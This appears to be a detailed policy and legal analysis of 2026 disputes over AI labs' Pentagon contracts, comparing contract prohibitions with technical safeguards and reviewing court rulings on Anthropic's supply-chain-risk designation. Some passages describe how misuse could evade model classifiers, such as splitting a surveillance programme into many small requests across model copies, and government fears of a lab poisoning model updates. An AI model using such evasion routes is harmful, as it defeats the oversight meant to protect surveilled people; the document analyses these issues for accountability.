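Close relations may weaken oversight of both sides, because the tester and the company come to depend on each other. The government's review of new models shows how this could happen. In early September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model under a framework that could give officials access for up to 30 days. Altman called this a "productive process". The framework is still unpublished, so the public and companies outside the process can learn little about how it works. The same week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the testing centre, appeared on stage with Altman at a meeting of G20 ministers.

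None of this proves favouritism. A serious reply to the objection is that officials on good terms with a lab can see an unreleased model that a hostile lab would hide, and that they have to keep some findings secret because attackers could use them. The review also seems to have had some effect. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had made changes during its talks with officials, though Altman did not say what they were. He said testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

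Outsiders cannot check whether those changes made the model safer, or whether officials let a serious problem pass. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have already attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Contracts have been no easier to examine. The Intercept had to go to court for papers, which still came heavily redacted. Neuberger's own version of the partnership would allow less secrecy, since she wants agencies to disclose enough for an informed citizen to see that they respect constitutional protections.

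A close relationship with the government could also reward the company that concedes first. By 27 February, according to Fortune (2026), both OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts allowing all lawful uses. Each agreement made Anthropic's refusal look more unusual and made Anthropic easier to replace. A lab that expects its rivals to concede has a reason to concede first, even if every lab would prefer to hold out.

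OpenAI says it tried to prevent this. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to resolve matters with Anthropic, and it publicly opposed the designation. It also argues that its technical controls protect its red lines better than Anthropic's contract did, though one of its safety researchers, Leo Gao, called the added restrictions "window dressing". Equal terms would remove one unfair advantage, but they would not restore the bargaining power Anthropic lost once the Pentagon had an alternative.

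Refusing did bring Anthropic some rewards from outside government. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that weekend. On 19 November the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian daily Adevărul. But Anthropic also claims that its exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, which a smaller lab might not have survived. In October it argued that the appeals court ruling against it leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, has called the ruling "troubling", and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that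 the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If Anthropic and CCIA are right, companies have more reason to concede early than they did in February.

Another objection is that the argument assumes the government obeys the law. Altman told questioners that the US government "does its best to follow law and policy". A few days later he said it would be "bad for society" if companies stopped working with the government because they disliked who was in charge. Gizmodo reported this under the headline *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*, which raises the problem that a company deferring to whoever holds office has no protection if that person abuses their power.

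Michael answered that the Pentagon "will ALWAYS adhere to the law", in a post that Finviz reprinted. However, Judge Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights. Altman later became more cautious. In an interview quoted in TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’*, he said that he still mostly trusted the system of checks and balances, but had been "miscalibrated" about how intensely people mistrust the government. He has a fair point that companies can't refuse to deal with every government they distrust, particularly if the alternative is to leave it with worse tools. But a company can work with officials on stated conditions, and stop if they break them, without assuming that they will behave well.

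### Did the deal calm things down?

Altman said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal led to a de-escalation between the Pentagon and the industry, and that otherwise people would go on calling the company "rushed and uncareful". He thought he had already seen promising signs.

On 2 March the Pentagon agreed to add language on domestic surveillance to OpenAI's contract, and OpenAI said the department planned a working group with the leading labs and cloud providers. Altman conceded the same day that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as SFist's *Sam Altman Admits Friday Pentagon Deal Was Rushed* (2026) reports, and said he hoped Anthropic would get the same terms. But two days later, Anthropic received the formal designation. In the TechRadar interview later that spring, Altman was still calling on both sides to "stop the escalation".

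In early September, a day after Lutnick spoke publicly about Anthropic, Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld one of the two designations, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, by Morse (2026), predicted that the court would probably grant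 it.

That same day, the morning after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms of service ruled out things the Pentagon needed, such as battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than the two exceptions Anthropic asked for in February, so he may have been describing its standard terms. He did not accuse the company of planning sabotage. When the interviewer asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic prohibits, which leaves room for other uses.

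The deal therefore failed Altman's test, at least by late November. The Pentagon's open fight in February was with Anthropic, so any de-escalation had to include that company, even though Altman could reply that he meant the industry as a whole and that OpenAI's relations with the government stayed good.

The deal did not necessarily make matters worse, since Trump and Hegseth had both posted their orders before OpenAI announced it. Altman said he was trying to avoid "a much worse outcome", and he may have helped to do so. Without a replacement for Claude, the Pentagon would have had a stronger reason to carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. But having a replacement also made it easier to exclude Anthropic and to keep it excluded. The Pentagon did not use the act to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and nine months later it was still defending the designation.

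## What do contract terms and technical controls protect?

OpenAI and Anthropic both objected to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI also had a third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The Pentagon treated the companies differently partly because they upheld their red lines in very different ways.

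Anthropic wanted the contract to name the forbidden uses, so that they would stay forbidden even if they were legal. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but had the contract cite laws that it believed already ruled out the worst uses. It also kept control of its safety stack. In a question session that Slashdot reproduces, Altman said documents mattered too, but that if he could pick only one he would "rather rely on technical safeguards".

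The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks the main difference between a contract that names a prohibition and one that relies on existing law is who interprets the limit. A company can enforce a named prohibition as its own rule, whereas Pentagon lawyers decide what existing law permits, at least until a court disagrees.

Neither contract is public in full. OpenAI has released two paragraphs of its agreement and two sentences of an amendment. Outsiders know about Anthropic's terms from court papers and the company's descriptions. A definition elsewhere in OpenAI's contract could change the meaning of the released clauses, so any reading of them is provisional.

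### Lawful purposes and autonomous weapons

OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", if the use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". Requiring uses to be lawful adds no restriction beyond existing law. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the other conditions add nothing either, because the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and could write its own protocols. That may go slightly too far, since OpenAI could object if the Pentagon ignored a protocol that existed when they signed. But OpenAI would still be relying on the Pentagon's own rules, and Pentagon lawyers would usually be the first to notice a breach.

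The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This forbids little, because those rules seldom require human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

The main policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. Other weapons either let an operator halt an attack or attack only targets that an operator has selected. All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this does not require manual control or a "human in the loop". A commander can meet the requirement by assessing the surroundings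 and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

OpenAI's clause refers to human "control", while the directive requires human "judgment". On a strict reading, Pentagon policy may almost never require human control, so the clause would forbid almost nothing. On a more generous reading, the two words are equivalent, and the clause forbids only what the directive already forbids. Anthropic's exception would have ruled out full autonomy with today's models, whatever the directive allowed.

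The directive's terms are also loose. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The panel's proposal would define the phrase to require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* adds that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could therefore change what these weapons are allowed to do by revising doctrine and policy alone.

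The clause ends by citing the directive's requirement for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. If this sentence binds the Pentagon, it is the most useful part of the clause, because using an untested model in a weapon would be a breach. But the Pentagon does the testing, and OpenAI's engineers might never learn if it skipped a step in a programme they did not work on.

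### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must meet those standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that OpenAI's published wording does not fix the law at a certain date. Contracts ordinarily refer to the law in force when the parties act. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), savings institutions had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Congress later changed the accounting rules to their disadvantage. The Supreme Court held that the new rules applied, leaving only the question of whether the government owed damages. To fix the date, lawyers use an explicit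 "freezing clause", which appears mostly in international investment agreements and is absent from OpenAI's published text.

Their cases are strongest on what Congress may do, but OpenAI doesn't need to stop Congress from legislating. A department can, in principle, promise to do less than the law allows, including by continuing to follow its old policy. The evidence that the Pentagon made such a promise is weak. OpenAI's best argument is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but that date appears only in the sentence about testing. The bar on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date, and the surveillance clause refers to "applicable DoD directives". Even if OpenAI won, it might get money rather than a change in what the Pentagon does.

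On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. If the revision did shorten testing, the Pentagon would still have to meet the 2023 standard for OpenAI's models under OpenAI's interpretation, whereas under the ordinary interpretation the new standard would apply to them immediately.

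The Department of Homeland Security's AI policy shows how easily an agency can loosen its own rules. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* describes a version that took effect in September 2026. That version kept a ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals but let the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans.

### The surveillance clause, before and after 2 March

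OpenAI's original clause required any handling of private information to comply with several authorities, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and Executive Order 12333 on intelligence work. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". That left room for monitoring under even a weak constraint, and for whatever the authorities permitted. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* notes that all of these authorities were in force before 2013, when Snowden's leaks revealed that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

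After a public backlash, the Pentagon and OpenAI amended the agreement. The new text bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also says "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercial personal data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, considered this an improvement if carried out in good faith, because current law lets intelligence agencies analyse commercial databases about Americans. On its natural reading, the amendment restricts the Pentagon more than the law does, which the Pentagon had refused to let Anthropic do.

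*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a post in which Carson also imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get round the clause. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has FISA's technical meaning, which concerns intercepting communications, so analysing purchased data does not count. The lawyer could also read "tracking" and "monitoring" as activities that continue over time, which would leave single searches unrestricted. But the clause expressly covers the "use" of commercially acquired information, and that wording would have very little effect if analysing such information were never a breach.

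The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, explains that the government usually describes its collection of Americans' data under Executive Order 12333 as incidental to foreign intelligence work. It can expect to collect data on a great many Americans and still say that it did not intend to watch them. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, but OpenAI has not published such a definition. Someone looking for a breach would also need to know why an official ran a search, which may not be clear from the search itself.

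OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. According to Axios, Altman said they would need "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement. OpenAI quoted no contract language for this exclusion. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

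A planned working group might help with such questions. OpenAI said it would bring together leaders from the labs and cloud providers with the Pentagon's policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI did not say the group would have the power to interpret contracts or settle disputes.

### What the technical layer adds

OpenAI keeps its models on cloud servers, and Pentagon users send requests to them through an API, a connection between computer programs. Every request therefore passes through OpenAI's safety systems. The company says it can update the classifiers in those systems and independently check that nobody has crossed its red lines. Engineers with security clearances work with the Pentagon's users, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

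Good classifiers can stop misuse before it happens, whereas a contract usually gives the company grounds for complaint afterwards. Mulligan said OpenAI could also change its safeguards "at our discretion" if its models answered requests they should refuse. Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control over its safeguards may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the express terms Anthropic wanted.

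OpenAI was less fair when it claimed that Anthropic had relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov also had trained refusals and classifiers, and according to thezvi, Anthropic had engineers working with the Pentagon who could monitor queries. But the California court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and that finding is better evidence than thezvi's blog post, which relies partly on private sources. If OpenAI has described its own arrangement accurately, it can see much more than Anthropic could.

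A model could still miss a breach of contract terms. Understanding AI notes that officials could divide a surveillance programme among many copies of a model, none of which would have enough context to recognise the programme. An engineer might work out what was happening, but exposing a classified programme could end their career or lead to prosecution.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request. The company claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, but it also agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, and the published text doesn't establish which term prevails. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys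 them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On his account, the safeguards are secure only while OpenAI's models are good enough that the Pentagon will tolerate the restrictions.

The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might change Claude through an update, because OpenAI says its contract lets it change the safeguards around a model already in use. If remote changes were the main danger, OpenAI's deal should have worried the Pentagon more. The Pentagon's different reactions to the two companies are easier to explain by its greater trust in OpenAI than by the technology.

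Terminating the contract is a blunt remedy because it withdraws the model from every user, including users who have done nothing wrong. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later. Under an "other transaction agreement", such as Anthropic's, the parties negotiate the remedies. OpenAI has not disclosed which kind it signed. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. OpenAI could face the same response if the military came to depend on its models.

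### Does cloud deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need "edge deployment", which means running the model on the drone or other device itself. This argument has some merit, because a drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model on a distant server, and militaries want autonomous weapons partly for places where communications fail. In March, Understanding AI also judged the most advanced models too large to fit comfortably inside a drone and poorly suited to aiming in real time.

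But the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what its operator does, regardless of where the computer is. Suppose a model on a server studies video from several drones, chooses a target and sends the coordinates to one of them, which attacks without anyone approving the choice. That would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though no part of OpenAI's model would have left the cloud. The drone would need only a connection and simpler software to steer it. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made no difference, because the Pentagon would run the model in the cloud anyway.

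Cloud deployment therefore rules out only one way of building these weapons, and any limits on the others depend on OpenAI's classifiers and the weapons clause. It also does little to restrict a more immediate use, in which the model recommends targets and a person approves them. The Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign. An essay published by the think tank CEPA warns that as such systems improve, the person's role may shrink from judging each target to handling exceptions. OpenAI has published no clause that sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per person.

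These questions will probably matter more as the Pentagon buys more drones. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### One request under both designs

Suppose an analyst at a military command has a commercial dataset of phone locations in an American city. The analyst asks a model to list the phones that visited a particular mosque last month, infer where each owner lives, and write a profile of each owner.

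The military has bought data of this kind. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of them were Americans, the data covered nearly a million. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from inside the United States without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to obtain such records from a phone company, but the agency concluded in an internal memo that the ruling did not apply to purchases.

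Mulligan said the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale. The agency's memo suggests otherwise, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that current law does not restrict the government from buying such data and having AI analyse it. No independent court has ruled on the purchases, so the Pentagon could treat the analyst's request as lawful.

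**Anthropic's design** forbids mass surveillance of Americans, even when it is lawful. Profiling everyone in the city would clearly break that rule. Profiling the visitors to one mosque is a harder case, because Anthropic has not published a definition of "mass". Amodei would probably object, since he worries about commercial records being combined into a picture of each person's life. Claude might refuse the request, but Anthropic would not see it. If Claude complied, Anthropic would probably learn of the breach only if someone at the Pentagon reported it.

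OpenAI's February terms would probably have allowed the request. The analyst could have stated a foreign intelligence purpose, limited the search to one building and a few weeks, and argued that this was not "unconstrained monitoring".

**OpenAI's amended terms** are much less favourable to the analyst, because the analyst is deliberately using purchased data to learn about particular people. The analyst's best defence would be that the search is for a foreign suspect and the Americans appear in it incidentally. If the analyst worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the system should not be available at all.

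The request would also reach OpenAI's servers. A classifier might well stop a message that mentions a mosque and asks for home addresses. It would be less likely to catch thousands of separate requests, each for the overnight location of one numbered device. If OpenAI did notice, the Pentagon could reply that its lawyers had approved the work. OpenAI would then have to decide whether this was a breach or a lawful decision it disliked. Altman has said he would switch the system off in the first case but not in the second.

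Anthropic's wording is clearer about what is prohibited, while OpenAI's system gives the company a better chance of detecting prohibited requests. A contract that named the prohibition and let the company see how customers use the model would protect Americans better than either design alone.

The Pentagon has a reasonable worry that named prohibitions can block ordinary work. Emil Michael said Anthropic's proposed wording would have stopped Pentagon employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases for recruitment. According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, which could include their movements and card transactions. A ban on profiling Americans in bulk, with an exception for recruitment, would have answered Michael's objection without permitting that analysis.

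### The companies that signed later

xAI agreed to supply models for classified work in February, and Google followed in late April. The Information obtained some of Google's terms, which eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes. Google and the Pentagon agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the country, or for autonomous weapons and the selection of their targets, unless people have "appropriate" oversight and control.

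This sentence names the forbidden uses, as Anthropic wanted, and it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clause does not. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the wording could be read to permit even mass surveillance if the Pentagon considered its oversight "appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers had objected to the phrase "as appropriate" in the Pentagon's drafts for much the same reason. Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

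Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. On these reported terms, Google's contract and technical controls both protect it less than OpenAI's do. Google can still decline particular work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*.

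On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some companies were still finalising the details, and that the Pentagon gave no prices or start dates. Michael defended working with more companies, saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

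Having several suppliers protects the military if one fails or withdraws. It also weakens each company's safeguards, because a user refused by one model may be able to try another. The companies also have different kinds of control. According to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026), Amazon and Microsoft provide infrastructure, while Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX provide models. Reflection, a startup, plans to make open models, which customers can run on their own computers. Its developers would then have no safety stack between the user and the model unless the Pentagon agreed to keep one.

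The Pentagon has said that the agreements allow "lawful operational use", but it has not published them. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight. Warren (2026) also asked whether the terms were identical, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company wording that it had denied Anthropic. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to make the same terms available to every lab, but Google's reported terms are different. Warren also asked whether OpenAI's contract still had the same language in May as in February.

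## Can a government blacklist a company for its safety limits?

So far, the answer depends on which statute the government uses. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under Section 3252 was unlawful. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's other designation of the company, under Section 4713. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain because of the limits Anthropic places on the model, but it can't order defence contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company, as Hegseth tried to do in his post on X.

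### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Section 3252 protects the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." such a system "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the way it works. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon said the danger came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

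Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Much of its definition matches the older statute's, but the threat can come from "any person" rather than "an adversary", and the list of dangerous acts is different. CCIA, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes the list as "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate". The aim of these acts must be to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the operation of the technology.

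The older list ends with "subvert" and the newer one with "manipulate". A company might manipulate a system openly and with good intentions, but it could hardly subvert one that way. The judges disagree mostly because of this difference.

The cases went to different courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to Section 4713 designations. That court had only one designation to review. All other claims went to Lin's trial court, so she judged the government's whole response to Anthropic, including the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

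### Judge Lin's ruling on speech

Lin first blocked all three measures temporarily, in an injunction on 26 March that restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

By then the government had stopped defending much of what Hegseth had posted. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic.

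In August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on every claim except the one that the president had exceeded his own authority. A few agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order won on some claims.

To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government argued that a dispute over contract terms involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had argued publicly about the proper limits on government use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking.

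Lin relied mainly on the officials' own words to determine the government's reasons. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael cited the company's statements to the press as one reason its risk level had risen.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms silently. Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government praised the company and granted it security clearances. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If it did fear that, accepting the Pentagon's terms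 would not have spared Anthropic the designation, so the company's refusal alone can't explain it.

This part of her ruling is open to question. Trump complained that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service", which is a complaint about the contract. Hegseth had also threatened the designation in a private meeting, as the penalty for refusing a clause, two days before Amodei published his refusal. He might well have carried out the threat even if Amodei had refused in private. The extent of the government's response is stronger evidence of retaliation. The government announced the punishment before making any formal finding, banned Claude at agencies with no military role, and called for a boycott it had no power to order.

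Courts usually give the government more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Judge Lin held that the government had gone well beyond a customer's role, and that it would lose even under the more lenient test for employers and customers. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

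### No basis for expecting sabotage

The government also had to show that Anthropic met the definition in Section 3252, and its account of the danger kept changing. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A week later, Michael filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk of future updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a later version.

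Lin found no evidence for that fear either. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. It had audited its existing Anthropic technology for intrusions and did not claim to have found any. Many other suppliers could also hide something harmful in an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from them because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

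She also pointed to the government's continuing work with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. This evidence is less decisive than Lin suggests, because the government could trust a company to find software flaws without wanting its model in weapons systems. But it would be strange for officials to give this work to a company they really expected to sabotage its own products.

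Section 3252 also requires the defence secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth's post, while he was still negotiating with the company.

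The obvious alternative to blacklisting Anthropic was to stop buying Claude. The government replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor to other companies. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover it. The government's point may deserve more weight than she gave it, because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude.

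Finally, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice of the allegations and a chance to answer them. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court found that the label damaged Hesai's reputation and took away its right to compete for some contracts, so the Pentagon owed it a fair procedure. Lin reasoned that Anthropic could have quickly corrected the Pentagon's mistake about the company's access to deployed models.

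### How the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result

The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the 8 April order by Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

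At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a duty to look for less intrusive measures and that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported the exchange. Anthropic later failed to block the label.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He started with the ordinary meaning of the words. To "manipulate", he wrote, is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Applying them to Claude, he reasoned that Anthropic skillfully controls the model's design, since it acknowledges training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the Pentagon cannot use Claude for a task it refuses. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that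 Katsas called the danger of Anthropic manipulating its product a "certainty".

The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. Anthropic's openness about its restrictions did not help its case either, because under this reading manipulation need not be secret.

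The majority still had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and it deferred considerably to the department on national security. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court had some evidence of refusals. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from PJ Media, a conservative site that welcomed the ruling, mentions government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. In the California case, Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that government customers had otherwise praised Claude's performance.

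The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, not for its public views on AI safety. On procedure, the judges accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on urgent national security grounds, as Morse explains, although Lin had found no such urgency.

The text of Section 4713 gives the majority real support. Congress dropped the word "adversary" in 2018. It also attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts on the list, which suggests that the others need no malice. And a soldier whose software refuses an order during a mission is in the same danger whatever the developer's motive.

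But the majority's definition excludes very little. Every software company skilfully arranges what its product does, and most design their products not to do certain things. If ordinary design counts as manipulation, the main limit on the Pentagon's power is whether a court finds its fears reasonable, and the majority said courts should be especially deferential on that question.

### Henderson's dissent

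Judge Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. In the passages that CCIA quotes, she says Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the history of the law, to reach the opposite conclusion. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which reverses her position.)

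Judges often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and the extraction of data. A company that tells its customer in advance what a product will refuse to do is behaving very differently from a saboteur. This argument is weakest on "extract data", because a supplier can extract data openly and for innocent reasons, but Congress was probably thinking of theft, since the statute is about supply chain security.

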